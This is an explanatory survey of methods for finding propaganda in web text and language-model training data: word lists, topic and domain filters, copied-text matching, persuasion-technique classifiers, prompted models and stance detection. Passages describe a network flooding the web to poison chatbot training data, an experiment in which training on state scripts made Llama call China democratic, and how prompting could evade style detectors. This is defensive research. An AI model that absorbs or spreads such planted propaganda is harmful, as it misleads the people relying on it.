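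Even a good list of biased words is limited because it treats each word separately. Hube and Fetahu (2018), in *Neural Based Statement Classification for Biased Language*, trained a neural network to recognise biased statements. It reached a precision of 0.917, an improvement of over 30% on methods that relied on word lists and other hand-made features.

### How well the scores match propaganda

Faye, Icard and colleagues (2024), in *Exposing propaganda*, compared VAGO's scores with people's judgements. Six annotators read 95 French articles that mentioned Russia or Ukraine, about half from propaganda sites and half from national newspapers, with the web addresses removed. The annotators easily told the two groups apart. VAGO's opinion score had a correlation of 0.38 with the number of annotators who called an article subjective, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. For the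 label "propaganda", the highest correlation with any VAGO score was 0.25, which means the score accounts for about 6% of the variation in the label. This correlation was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

The vagueness score didn't significantly match the label "vague" either (0.16). The annotators' guide defined a vague article as one with few details or specific facts, while 96% of VAGO's list consists of adjectives of degree and quality. A score's name can be misleading, so anyone who uses a word list should read the words in it.

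Scores like these work better for comparing large groups of articles. *Propaganda Forensics* (Icard, Vuichard and colleagues, 2026) compared 2,646 French articles from 84 fake news sites belonging to a pro-Russian campaign with 2,385 articles from a mainstream French newspaper group. The propaganda had an average subjectivity score of 0.54, against 0.48 for the newspapers. Its average objectivity score was 0.55, against 0.74 for the newspapers, and it scored lower on 19 of 20 topics. The objectivity score compares names and other factual markers with subjective ones. The propaganda was also more negative according to both a French emotion list and three language models.

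With thousands of articles, a gap of 0.06 in subjectivity is easy to establish statistically, but the score may not reliably separate individual propaganda articles from news, because two groups with averages that close may overlap almost completely. Some of the gap may also come from who wrote the articles, since language models wrote the propaganda and people wrote the news.

The newspapers and the propaganda differed more clearly in how often they used quotations, which appeared in 32% of newspaper sentences and 11% of propaganda sentences. This makes the failure on quotations in the table above more serious, because a simple list counts quoted words against the reporter, and honest reporting contains more of them.

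One of the campaign's articles still contained the language model's checklist of the instructions it had followed. They were to rewrite an existing article in French, leave out any mention of other media, condemn President Macron and talk about Putin positively. The checklist is direct evidence of intent, which a page rarely contains. It also helps explain the low rate of quotation, and suggests that a style score is unreliable when the author wants to avoid detection. An operator could probably remove much of the difference in style by telling the model to quote two officials and avoid adjectives.

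### Deleting whole topics

A topic rule deletes pages because of their subject, regardless of how they are written. *TildeOpen LLM* describes how and why such a rule was applied to the Russian training data for TildeOpen, a language model with 30 billion parameters for 34 European languages.

They first filtered by domain, removing pages in every language from sites on public lists and their own lists, including the Russian outlets that the European Union has banned since 2022 and sites that Latvia's media regulator has restricted. They considered themselves legally obliged to follow those bans. But they still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the remaining Russian text.

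They then sorted the remaining Russian text into 200 clusters with latent Dirichlet allocation, a method that finds groups of words that tend to appear in the same documents. The most typical words might be "goal", "coach" and "league" in one cluster, and "missile", "front" and "brigade" in another. They deleted the clusters with keywords related to geopolitics, history, war and LGBT people, which removed about 5% of Russian documents. The finished training set still had 77.5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of Russian, more than any other language except English, German, French and Polish.

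They did this partly because of deliberate manipulation. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian sites, published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently more to get into language models' training data than to reach human readers. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots and found that they repeated the network's false stories in about a third of their answers.

This is a strong argument for blocking the network's domains, but not for deleting everything else on the same topics. The makers justified that with a different argument, based on Russian law. Since March 2022, publicly opposing the war in Ukraine has been a crime in Russia, with sentences of up to 15 years, and since 2023 the law has effectively banned any public statement on LGBT rights that departs from the state's position. Most Russian web text comes from inside Russia, so the makers argued that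 it shows one viewpoint on these topics because the state has suppressed the others. They argued that a model trained on this text would learn that viewpoint as if most Russian speakers had freely arrived at it.

I think this reasoning is sound as far as it goes.

It would be hard to build a balanced picture of the war from pages whose writers could go to prison for disagreeing, but a topic rule also deletes pages by people who disagreed anyway. The deleted clusters would include an exiled newspaper's report on Russian casualties, a memoir of a Soviet labour camp and an advice page for gay teenagers. If the law has made such pages rare, each one is harder to replace. The rule also leaves in any propaganda about other subjects, such as the economy or vaccines.

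The makers acknowledge part of this drawback, writing that such strict filtering may have lost "societal and cultural nuances", for example from forum discussions. They also report that they didn't review the finished model for political bias, because suitable tests don't exist for most of its languages and tests based on American culture wouldn't be valid for Europeans. Training a second model without the filter for comparison would have cost too much, so there is no evidence on whether the filter made the model's answers more or less balanced. The makers warn that the model may still produce Russian propaganda.

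### Blocking domains

A domain rule needs a list of outlets, a web address for each one and a decision about which kinds of outlet to block. WorldStateMedia, Li and colleagues' dataset of state media pages, shows how much work each takes.

The researchers began with State Media Monitor's list of state media companies and the newspapers, stations and agencies they run. The list didn't give web addresses in a consistent form, so the researchers used a language model to generate candidate addresses, checked each by hand and searched for replacements when one was wrong. This produced 1,183 addresses for 640 media companies. They then searched FineWeb, a large public collection of web pages for training language models, and kept every page whose domain was on their list. After they dropped countries and languages with few pages, 118 million pages remained.

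State media made up 0.36% of pages in the English part of FineWeb in 2013. Its share peaked at about 0.6% in early 2017 and had fallen to 0.19% by 2025. These shares are small, but the total includes shops, recipes and every other kind of page. The share is far higher in some languages with less text online, reaching 7.8% in Belarusian and 17.8% in Uyghur.

The mix of outlets changed much more than the total. Outlets that State Media Monitor grades as controlled supplied 39% of English state media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. Their share rose in 2016 because the number of controlled pages more than doubled. From 2024 it rose mainly because independent public broadcasters began to refuse web crawlers, and their page count fell several-fold. A new crawl may therefore give a more one-sided collection than an old one, even if no outlet has changed what it publishes.

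The grading of outlets matters just as much. Since the U.S. Agency for Global Media was regraded, a rule that blocks controlled outlets would delete about 9 million American pages that it would have kept before 2025. That is more than the 8.3 million English pages from Russian state media. Many of those American pages were published years before the new grade, but the researchers applied the 2025 grades to every year. To check the effect on the overall trend, they used the 2022 grades instead, and the controlled share still rose steeply, from 33% to 82%. For filtering individual pages, it would be better to use the grade the outlet had when it published the page.

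The dataset also suggests that TildeOpen, which applied a topic filter only to Russian, had reason to check other languages. State media supplies 1.0% of Russian pages in the multilingual part of FineWeb, compared with 3.1% of Hungarian pages, 3.4% of Turkish pages and 7.0% of Serbian pages in Latin script. In all four languages, over 90% of the state media content comes from controlled outlets. TildeOpen's makers justified filtering only Russian by saying that the other languages come from places where people can and do express a range of views. These figures don't refute that, because a state can control a broadcaster without imprisoning people for dissent.

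Unlike a word list, a domain rule catches calm, selective propaganda as easily as strident propaganda. But it also catches everything else the outlet publishes. The sample pages in WorldStateMedia include a Qatari newspaper's football story about Manchester United and a South African site's article on a new album by the singer Davido, and all the state media pages from both countries count as controlled.

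Domain lists also go out of date. WorldStateMedia uses outlets' current addresses, so it probably undercounts outlets that have moved. Propagandists who set up new sites are a bigger problem. All 84 of the fake French news sites that Icard and colleagues studied have since shut down, and a list of their addresses would not help detect new ones.

### Matching copied text

When the same text appears on many sites, a program can search for the text instead of the site's address. Waight and colleagues did this for Chinese state media. They used about 420,000 newspaper articles that an earlier study had traced to scripts from the central government, and about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches "Xi Jinping Thought". They compared these with the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, another public collection of training data.

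The program breaks each document into overlapping sequences of five words and measures how many sequences two documents share. The measure is cosine similarity, which runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical texts. If no sequence repeats within a document, the formula is:

similarity = shared sequences / √(sequences in document A × sequences in document B)

Suppose a script has 100 sequences, a web page has 400 and they share 40. The similarity is 40 / √(100 × 400), or 0.2, which is the cut-off the researchers used. They set it that low because web pages also contain menus, advertisements and other articles. Even so, the method would miss a page that contained the whole script if the page had more than 2,500 sequences in total, because the similarity would be below 0.2.

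To check the cut-off, two research assistants judged whether pairs of documents contained text copied from each other or from a common source. Among pairs with a similarity between 0.2 and 0.3, one assistant found copying in 85.6% and the other in 94.8%. Their overall agreement was moderate (kappa 0.66). Most matched pages shared only some sections with the state article.

In total, 3.1 million documents matched state text, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of CulturaX. For comparison, the same program matched only 0.13% of a similar number of Chinese Wikipedia articles. Among pages that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3% to 24%, so most pages on each topic didn't match. The method finds only some of the state's influence, but these shares give a rough idea of how much unmatched text a topic rule would delete along with the scripted text.

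The researchers searched the matched documents' web addresses for government domains and 3,383 Chinese news sites, but only 12.2% came from one of these domains. Blocking them all would have missed nearly nine in ten of the matched pages, although the list surely left out some official sites, and searching for a domain name inside a web address sometimes gives false matches. The ten sites with the most matches included state news outlets, but also a biotech company, a machinery manufacturer and a site for reading fiction. Together, the ten had about 21,000 matches, less than 1% of the total, so blocking them would have removed very few of the matched pages.

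State propaganda turned up on a machinery company's website. Some sites reprint scripted articles, but the researchers think such text more often appears because standard official phrases have spread across the Chinese internet. A match is therefore good evidence of where the wording came from, but much weaker evidence of what the page's author wanted. A company that copies a paragraph of party language may only be trying to look respectable, and a critic who quotes the same paragraph to attack it would also match.

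The method's main weakness is rewriting. Under the French campaign's checklist, the language model had to make each article different from its source while preserving the essence, and an article that does this well shares few five-word sequences with the original. But Icard and colleagues found that nearly 10% of the campaign's articles shared more than half their sentences with another one in the campaign, compared with 2.5% of the mainstream articles. Comparing suspicious pages with each other can therefore find some campaigns even when nobody has the original text, though in this case it would have missed about nine articles in ten.

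### What state text does to a model

Finding state text in training data doesn't show that the text affects the model. To test for an effect, Waight and colleagues took Llama 2 13b, an open model trained on very little Chinese, and continued its training separately on three sets of up to 64,000 Chinese documents: scripted news, other state-controlled news on similar topics and from similar dates, and random CulturaX pages that belonged to neither group. They then gave every version the same English training in answering questions and asked each one 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system. They used GPT-4o, another language model, to judge whether each answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's answer.

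After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the version trained on random web pages both answered that it is, but the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country.

The scripted articles had a stronger effect than other state-controlled news about similar events, so the topic alone can't explain the result. But all three sets made the answers more favourable, including the random pages with the matched documents removed. Deleting every page that matches a known script would probably reduce this kind of influence without eliminating it.

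The size of the effect may not carry over to commercial models. The Llama model was trained on the state articles last, and models tend to be more affected by the text that comes at the end of their training. In ordinary training, the same articles would be scattered among billions of other pages. The researchers repeated the experiment with a newer model, Llama 3.1, but they don't know how companies train their models, so they describe the result as evidence that the mechanism is plausible.

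### What each rule catches and misses

The rules fail on different pages, which is a reason to combine them, as TildeOpen's developers did with domains and topics. But deleting every page that any rule flags also deletes all the pages that each rule flags by mistake.

| Rule | What it catches | What it misses | What it flags by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | Openly emotional or loaded wording | Calm propaganda, selective facts and insinuation in plain words | Quotations, denials and writing about propaganda |
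| Topic keywords | Propaganda on the chosen topics, from any site and in any style | Propaganda on every other topic | Dissent, history and neutral reporting on the chosen topics |
| Blocked domains | Everything from listed outlets, including calm or selective articles | New sites, unlisted sites and copies on other sites | Football, music and accurate news from listed outlets |
| Copied text | Known texts wherever they appear, including on unlisted sites | Rewritten articles, new articles and short texts inside very long pages | Critics who quote the text, and authors who repeat official phrases out of habit |

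## Training classifiers and prompting language models to find persuasion techniques

Word lists and copied-text searches find only wording that somebody has already written down. A classifier generalizes from labeled examples, so it may recognize "Do we want our children breathing Hale's next mistake?" as an appeal to fear, even though none of those words belongs on a list of frightening words. Most researchers build classifiers by fine-tuning, which means further training a language model on labeled examples after it has learned from a large amount of general text. The main alternative is prompting, where researchers give a chatbot-style model the text and a list of techniques and ask which techniques the text contains.

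### From a page to a set of labels

The program first splits the page into units, usually sentences or paragraphs, which limits what it can find. *When Agents Persuade* (Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt, 2026) leaves repetition out of its detector because the detector processes one sentence at a time, and a phrase that recurs in every paragraph looks unremarkable in any single sentence.

A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, then encodes each unit. It breaks the text into tokens, turns each token into a list of numbers and repeatedly adjusts those numbers according to the surrounding tokens. The numbers for "toxic" are therefore different in "toxic scheme" and "no toxic emissions".

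To label a whole sentence, the classifier combines the numbers into a weighted sum, z, with a separate set of weights for each technique. It converts z into a score between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training adjusts the weights so that p is high for sentences that annotators labeled with the technique and low for the rest. To mark exact passages, called spans, the classifier instead labels each token as the beginning of a span, inside a span or outside any span. In "say no to this toxic scheme", it should label "toxic" as the beginning, "scheme" as inside and the other words as outside.

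The next step is to set a threshold for each technique. Suppose the sentence about Hale's next mistake scores 0.81 for appeal to fear, 0.34 for doubt and 0.22 for loaded language. With a threshold of 0.5 for every technique, it gets one label. If the threshold for doubt is lowered to 0.3, it gets two. A lower threshold often makes sense for a rare technique, because a classifier that has seen few examples seldom gives it a high score. Thresholds may also need to vary by language. Hromadka, Smoleň and colleagues (2023), in *KInITVeraAI at SemEval-2023 Task 3*, calibrated one set for the languages in their training data and another for languages that weren't.

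A prompted model usually returns a list of techniques without these scores, but it can be asked to state its confidence. Jose and Greenstadt (2025), in *LLMs for Detection and Classification of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Parliamentary Debates*, kept only passages that the model quoted word for word with a confidence of at least 0.99. However, the model generates this number as text, like the rest of its answer, and may be right much less than 99% of the time when it writes "0.99".

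### From labels to a document score

Someone who wants to filter pages needs one decision per page, so the sentence labels have to be combined. The simplest rule flags a page if any sentence contains a technique. Other rules flag it if the number of such sentences, or their share of the page, is high enough. Here is how three rules treat four invented pages:

| Page | Sentences | Sentences with a hit | Any hit | At least 5 hits | At least 20% of sentences |
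|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northfield Residents page | 7 | 4 | Flag | Pass | Flag |
| News report on the incinerator | 25 | 1 | Flag | Pass | Pass |
| Minutes of the council meeting | 200 | 10 | Flag | Flag | Pass |
| Recycling guide that ends with a campaign appeal | 100 | 15 | Flag | Flag | Pass |

The any-hit rule flags everything. Suppose all the hits in the news report and the minutes are false alarms, and the classifier wrongly flags 5% of ordinary sentences. If its mistakes are independent, the chance that a harmless page of n sentences gets at least one false hit is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 30% for 7 sentences, 72% for 25 and almost 100% for 200. A 5% error rate per sentence isn't unusually bad, since a classifier that checks for 23 techniques and wrongly reports each one in only 0.2% of sentences will nearly reach it.

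Counting hits also penalises long documents. The minutes have more hits than the Northfield page only because they are almost 30 times as long. Density, the share of sentences with a hit, corrects for this, but it lets a writer hide an appeal in a long, neutral document. In the recycling guide, 12 of the 15 hits are in the last 15 sentences, but the 85 sentences before them bring the density down to 15%. Density is also unstable on very short pages. One false hit on a two-sentence page gives a density of 50%.

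A compromise is to score each page by its densest run of ten sentences, or by the whole page if it is shorter, and flag pages that score at least 50%. This catches both the Northfield page and the guide. If errors were independent, ten ordinary sentences would contain five false hits only about once in 16,000 runs, so the minutes would usually pass. But real errors cluster. If the minutes quote an angry speech at length, the classifier may flag the whole speech.

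Some classifiers skip this step and label the document directly, but length can still matter. GATE Cloud's *Multilingual Persuasion Technique Classifier*, an online service from the University of Sheffield, labels whole documents but ignores text after roughly the first 256 words. It would process the whole Northfield page but miss the appeal at the end of the guide.

### Scores from 2019 to 2023

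Early systems mostly classified whole articles. One of the best known is Proppy, from 2019. Jose and colleagues describe its dataset of about 51,000 articles, each labeled according to its outlet, with some 5,700 labeled as propaganda. A fairly simple statistical classifier reached an F1 of 0.83 on these labels.

Finding techniques was much harder. In a 2019 competition, teams had to find each passage and name its technique in a single task, and the best F1 was 0.25. For the next competition, *SemEval-2020 Task 11* (Da San Martino, Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues, 2020) therefore split finding and naming into separate tasks. It also dropped or merged the rarest techniques, which cut the list from 18 to 14. Forty-four teams submitted results.

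In the first task, teams had to find the passages that contained any technique. The winning team, from Hitachi, trained several transformers to label tokens and sentences at the same time, and combined them. It reached an F1 of 0.52, compared with 0.003 for passages placed at random. In the second task, the organisers supplied the correct passages and teams only had to name the technique. The winning team, ApplicaAI, used its own models to label extra text, then trained on those labels too. It named 64% of techniques correctly. A baseline that used only the length of each passage got 25%, because loaded language and name calling are very common and usually take just a few words.

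The 64% figure applies only when someone has already found the passages. Hitachi's system found 48% of the propaganda text. If a classifier then labeled 64% of that text correctly, about 31% of all the propaganda text would be found and correctly labeled. This is a rough estimate, since the passages a system finds may also be easier to label.

Small test sets also make it easy to overrate a system. Teams could check their scores on 75 development articles as often as they liked before the final test on 90 new ones. The team that came first on the development articles, with an F1 of 0.53, scored 0.37 on the final test and came 25th.

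SemEval-2023 Task 3 used the longer list of 23 techniques. Its articles were in nine languages, three of which were not in the training data. Hromadka and colleagues had the best results in six of the nine languages, including two of the new ones, with a single large multilingual model trained on all the available languages together.

### Why rare techniques pull the average down

*SheffieldVeraAI at SemEval-2023 Task 3* (Wu, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues, 2023) describes the work of a University of Sheffield team that also entered the 2023 competition. The team's work led to a classifier that journalists now use through a browser extension with more than 140,000 users. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (Milner, Foster and colleagues, 2026) reports that the classifier has a macro F1 of 0.24 and a micro F1 of 0.42, averaged over nine languages.

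Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each technique, so a technique with five examples counts as much as one with five hundred. Micro F1 pools the correct and incorrect labels across all techniques, so common techniques dominate it. Suppose a test contains 100 cases of loaded language and 5 straw men. The classifier finds 60 of the 100, with 40 false alarms, and none of the straw men, with 5 false alarms. F1 is 0.60 for loaded language and 0 for straw man, so macro F1 is 0.30, while micro F1 is 0.57.

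The gap between 0.24 and 0.42 means the Sheffield classifier is much worse on rare techniques than on common ones. For example, F1 scores of 0.50 on eight techniques and 0.10 on fifteen others would give a macro F1 of 0.24. Such a classifier could be useful for checking whether an article uses emotive wording, but it would be close to worthless for counting straw men.

Piskorski and colleagues found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned a model for each language in their Slavic corpus. Macro F1 over 25 techniques was 0.24 for Bulgarian, 0.23 for Polish and 0.07 for Russian, which had about a third as many training sentences as the other two. Scores for individual techniques varied far more. The Bulgarian model scored 0.68 for name calling and 0 for eight others.

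More training examples clearly help. The Polish training data had 176 sentences with an appeal to values, which supports an idea by linking it to something like fairness or tradition, and the model scored 0.61 for that technique. The Bulgarian data had 41, and the model scored 0. But the Polish data also had 176 sentences with repetition, for which the model scored only 0.21. More examples won't fix this, because a classifier that reads one sentence at a time can't compare a sentence with earlier ones. Straw man and red herring also depend on what came earlier, so they probably have the same problem.

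The test sets were small, so the individual scores are rough. The Polish test had only 19 appeals to values, and the Bulgarian one had 8. The Bulgarian test also had only two examples of guilt by association, too few to show whether the model can detect it.

### Fine-tuned models against prompted ones

The corpus paper also tests prompted models on an easier task. Piskorski and colleagues prompted five models, without giving any examples, to identify which of the six broad groups of techniques appeared in each sentence. The models were Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. All date from between July 2024 and April 2025, and most were small or cheap even then. Micro F1 ranged from 0.25 to 0.40, with the best results from Gemma 3 27B on Bulgarian. The models recognised attacks on reputation and manipulative wording best, and did poorly on calls to action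 and distractions.

Two studies of Indian news allow a more direct comparison. *Fine-grained Narrative Classification in Biased News Articles* (Afroz, Vardhan and colleagues, 2025) labels 1,266 articles about a disputed citizenship law and the farmers' protests that began in 2020. The labels include 20 persuasion techniques, assigned at the level of the whole article. The paper compares four fine-tuned models with GPT-4o mini, which was tested with a plain prompt and a two-stage prompt. The two-stage prompt had the model pick out broad categories of persuasion, then choose specific techniques within each.

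Afroz, Vardhan and Akhtar (2026), in *Reasoning for Propaganda Detection via Label-Guided CoT Optimisation*, then marked 3,922 passages in the same articles. They had a model write out its reasoning before marking a passage. They revised that reasoning over 25 rounds, kept each revision that improved the score, and used some of the results as examples in later prompts. They also tested their method on the English propaganda corpus from SemEval-2020. The table gives their results for Mistral Small 3.2, the only model they both fine-tuned and prompted. The last column shows the best result from the more elaborate prompting methods.

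| Task | Measure | Fine-tuned | Plain prompt | Elaborate prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Techniques in articles, citizenship law | Micro F1 | 0.46–0.49 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| | Macro F1 | 0.14–0.20 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Techniques in articles, farmers' protests | Micro F1 | 0.50–0.59 | 0.16 | 0.85 |
| | Macro F1 | 0.12–0.16 | 0.11 | 0.83 |
| Passages, Indian news | F1 by shared wording | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
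| | F1 by position | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Passages, SemEval-2020 corpus | F1 by shared wording | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| | F1 by position | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.16 |

With a plain prompt, GPT-4o mini scored well below the fine-tuned models on micro F1. On the citizenship law, it found 52% of the labels, compared with 33% to 38% for the fine-tuned models, but only about 20% of the labels it assigned were correct, compared with about 70% of theirs. A moderator who checks every flag by hand might reasonably prefer the prompted model because it misses fewer techniques. The two approaches scored about the same on macro F1, perhaps because a prompted model needs no training examples of the rare techniques.

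I don't think the two-stage results, which look like a breakthrough, should be relied on until someone repeats them. Gemma and Mistral models with the same two-stage prompt reached a micro F1 of only 0.22 to 0.49. The macro F1 of 0.83 on the farmers' protests is also surprising because several techniques had only one or two test examples, so the model would have had to get nearly all of these right. The arithmetic is a problem too. Average recall over the techniques, weighted by the number of examples of each, has to equal micro recall. The two figures match, apart from rounding, for every other system in the comparison, but for two-stage GPT-4o mini they are 0.77 and 0.73 on the citizenship law, and 0.91 and 0.85 on the farmers' protests. There may be a harmless explanation, but these scores can't all come from the same calculation on the same predictions.

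The passage experiments don't show that either fine-tuning or prompting is better in general, because the ranking depends on how the answers are scored. The fine-tuned model scored higher on how much wording a predicted passage shared with the correct one, though only very slightly on the SemEval corpus. Elaborate prompting scored higher on both datasets when the measure was how far the passages overlapped in position, as in SemEval-2020.

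Small changes to a prompt can greatly affect how well a model detects a technique. *Proactive Defense* (2025) compared prompts with and without a description of each technique. Adding the descriptions raised Llama 3 8B's score for whataboutism from 0.11 to 0.70, but lowered Gemma 2 27B's score for false dilemma from 1.00 to 0.53. A prompt therefore needs retesting on each technique whenever the model changes.

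Researchers have also started to use reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. *SlavicNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Piskorski, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2025) describes a shared task that covered parliamentary debates and social media posts in five languages. For their entry, Jose and Greenstadt prompted GPT-4o mini and OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Empowering Persuasion Detection in Slavic Texts through Two-Stage Generative Reasoning*, combined prompting and training by using Qwen3 32B as a teacher for another model.

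None of these experiments used a current frontier model. Even the October 2026 study tested GPT-4o mini (July 2024), Qwen3 32B (April 2025) and Mistral Small 3.2 (June 2025), and models have improved a lot since then. Anyone choosing a method today should test a current model on a few hundred labeled examples rather than assume from these studies that prompting does worse.

### The detector in *When Agents Persuade*

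Jose and colleagues needed a detector to measure how readily language models write propaganda. They cite Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, as one reason to study this. They started with the 2019 expert-labeled corpus, which gave them 350 propaganda articles and only 13 others. A classifier can't learn what ordinary news looks like from 13 articles, and one that labeled everything propaganda would be right 96% of the time on this data.

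To fix this, the researchers took 500 random articles from the Proppy dataset and had three experts relabel them, because the original labels were based only on each article's outlet. The experts agreed well (kappa 0.86), and the researchers kept 135 propaganda articles and 346 others, which brought the totals to 485 propaganda articles and 359 others. RoBERTa, a widely used transformer model, then reached an F1 of 0.98 after fine-tuning.

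Relabeling the articles improved on outlet-derived labels but left a shortcut in the data. Of the articles that aren't propaganda, 96% come from the Proppy dataset, while 72% of the propaganda comes from the other corpus. A classifier that learned only to tell the two datasets apart, for example by their formatting or the events they cover, would have an F1 of about 0.83. The detector must have learned more than this, because even if all its errors, about 2% of articles, were on Proppy articles, it would still have classified about 96% of those correctly. But it might have relied partly on the style of particular outlets, which a test on unseen outlets would reveal.

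Three experts then labeled 200 articles written by the language model Llama 3.1. The detector agreed with each expert about as well as the experts agreed with each other (kappa between 0.86 and 0.97, compared with an alpha of 0.83). This is good evidence that the detector works on Llama's articles. But the researchers had instructed Llama to write either propaganda or non-propaganda, so the sample probably had few borderline cases, such as heated editorials or charity appeals.

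The paper reports detector results for articles by Llama, GPT-4o and Mistral Small 3, but the experts checked only Llama's. The detector flagged none of GPT-4o's non-propaganda articles as propaganda, compared with 14% of Llama's and 25% of Mistral's. It may make more mistakes on Mistral's style, or Mistral may have written some propaganda when told not to. We can't tell which without human labels for Mistral's articles.

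To detect techniques, the researchers trained six separate classifiers, one for each of the most common techniques that a single sentence can show. F1 was 0.30 when they tried to mark exact phrases, and rose to 0.82 when they classified only whether a sentence contained the technique. This is far above the Sheffield classifier's macro F1 of 0.24, but the task was much easier, with six common techniques instead of 23.

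The classifiers still made some of the same mistakes as a word list. One flagged "Raw sugar prices are languishing at multi-year lows" as loaded language, and another flagged a sentence about praying for "our state" after an earthquake as flag-waving. The name-calling classifier tended to flag insults that a reporter was quoting. The doubt classifier mainly flagged questions, and its labels matched the experts' labels so poorly that the researchers dropped it from their later analysis.

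### Why article labels look solved and technique labels don't

One reason is that sentence-level errors matter less over a whole article. The technique classifiers counted an average of 24 techniques in each propaganda article that Llama wrote, and between one and three in each non-propaganda article that the models wrote. Even if half of the 24 were mistakes, the two kinds of article would still be easy to tell apart. When the classifiers are scored on labelling techniques, each of those mistakes lowers the score.

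Yes-or-no F1 can also be high because most of the texts contain a technique. One part of the SlavicNLP 2025 task was to decide only whether a paragraph contained any technique. *Fine‐Tuned Transformers for Detection and Classification of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages* (Loginova, 2025) reports an F1 of 0.92 on this part, which ranked third on average. If 80% of paragraphs contain a technique, a program that flags every paragraph scores 0.89. In the later Slavic corpus, about half of individual sentences contain one, so a high share of paragraphs would not be surprising. Such a score should always be compared with the score from flagging everything.

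Technique classifiers also learn from labels that people agree on less, and a model can't consistently match inconsistent labels. Even a stronger, current model might lose points for identifying a straw man that the annotators missed.

For the Indian dataset, Afroz and colleagues had the same annotators judge whether each article favoured the government, favoured the opposition or was neutral, and which persuasion techniques it used. The annotators agreed more on the political side (kappa 0.61) than on the techniques (0.31), so a classifier trained on such articles has more consistent labels for viewpoint than for technique.

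## Using stance and framing detectors as signals of persuasion

Stance and framing detectors can both find texts that lean one way, but a text can do so without trying to persuade anyone. Detecting an article's side is still an attractive way to look for persuasion, because annotators agree more about the side than about the techniques the article uses.

### Stance and sentiment

A stance detector takes a text and a target, which can be a person, a policy or a claim, and returns "for", "against" or "neither". Researchers used to train a separate model for each target, and *Stance Detection on Social Media* (2020) describes this as the basic practice. A prompted language model can handle any target the user names.

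A stance detector's result depends on the target as much as on the text. The Northfield page is against the incinerator, in favor of Thursday's meeting, and neither for nor against nuclear power. A text can also mention a target without taking a stance on it. Under the labeling rules in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), praising or condemning fascism counts as a stance, but asking what it is does not.

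Sentiment analysis measures how positive or negative a text is overall, without a target. People often use it as a substitute for stance detection because a ready-made word list can do it. This works well for film reviews, since an angry review is almost always against the film. It works much less well for politics, as these invented comments show:

| Comment | Sentiment | Stance toward the incinerator |
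|---|---|---|
| "I'm so proud of everyone who turned out to stop the incinerator." | Positive | Against |
| "I'm sick of the stink and the rats at that disgusting landfill. Build the incinerator." | Negative | For |
| "What a disgraceful plan. The incinerator will ruin this town." | Negative | Against |
| "The incinerator will be clean, quiet and a great help to the town." | Positive | For |

Most tweets both for and against Brett Kavanaugh's 2018 nomination to the US Supreme Court were negative. Opponents were angry about the sexual assault allegation against him, and supporters were angry that it was delaying his confirmation. Even a perfect sentiment classifier would therefore have been almost useless for telling the sides apart.

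### Models that ignore the target

In *tWT–WT*, Kaushal, Saha and Ganguly (2021) tested whether stance models use the target at all. They started with about 51,000 tweets about company mergers, where "support" roughly means that the tweet suggests the merger will go ahead. One tweet reported that analysts thought an Aetna–Humana merger was probable and an Anthem–Cigna merger unlikely. Its label is "support" if the target is Aetna–Humana and "refute" if the target is Anthem–Cigna, so a model that doesn't use the target can't label both correctly.

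A stance model given only the tweets had an average F1 of 0.72 on healthcare mergers. A model that was also given the target did no better, and the human score was 0.74. Ignoring the target worked because only 2% of the tweets had different labels for different targets. For the rest, words such as "approves" and "blocks" often indicated the label.

The researchers then built a version of the dataset in which this shortcut would fail. They paired tweets with unrelated mergers and added reversed targets that swap "support" and "refute". F1 fell to 0.26 for the model that saw only the tweets, barely above the 0.22 from random guessing. For the model that also saw the target, it fell to 0.51.

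Some texts reveal their stance without the target. The reply "That's a lie" denies the post above it, whatever the post claims. *Can We Identify Stance Without Target Arguments?* (2023) attributes part of the high scores to replies like this, but reports that models given the target still did poorly on replies that can't be classified without it.

A simple version of this test is to give a detector the same text with opposite targets, such as "building the incinerator" and "stopping the incinerator". If the output stays the same, the detector is probably responding to tone and may be labeling anger as opposition.

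### How well language models detect stance

*Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs* (Hilbig, 2026) compared nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 34 text classification tasks from political science. The best F1 scores for stance were 0.95 on the Kavanaugh tweets, 0.80 on texts about Donald Trump, 0.77 on tweets from a 2016 SemEval competition and 0.57 on another dataset. These scores are somewhat optimistic because the best of the nine models was chosen for each task after the results were known. Several of the datasets are also public, so the models may have seen the answers in training.

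Niu and Zhang (2026), in *SICI*, examined what makes some texts harder than others. They had a language model rate each pair of text and target from 0 to 4 on seven features:

- how hard the target is to see in the text
- how far the text's subject is from the target
- how indirectly the text expresses its stance
- how much background knowledge a reader needs
- how much context is missing
- how debatable the label is
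- how far the sentiment differs from the stance

They combined the ratings into an index from 0 to 1:

difficulty = 0.65 × (average rating / 4) + 0.35 × (highest rating / 4)

One sentence on the Northfield page reads, "Hale also promised the bypass would cost £4 million, and it cost £11 million." If this sentence is rated on its own with the incinerator as the target, plausible ratings would be 4, 4, 3, 1, 4, 2 and 0, which give a difficulty of 0.77. A reader of the whole page immediately sees that the sentence attacks the incinerator, even though it doesn't mention the incinerator.

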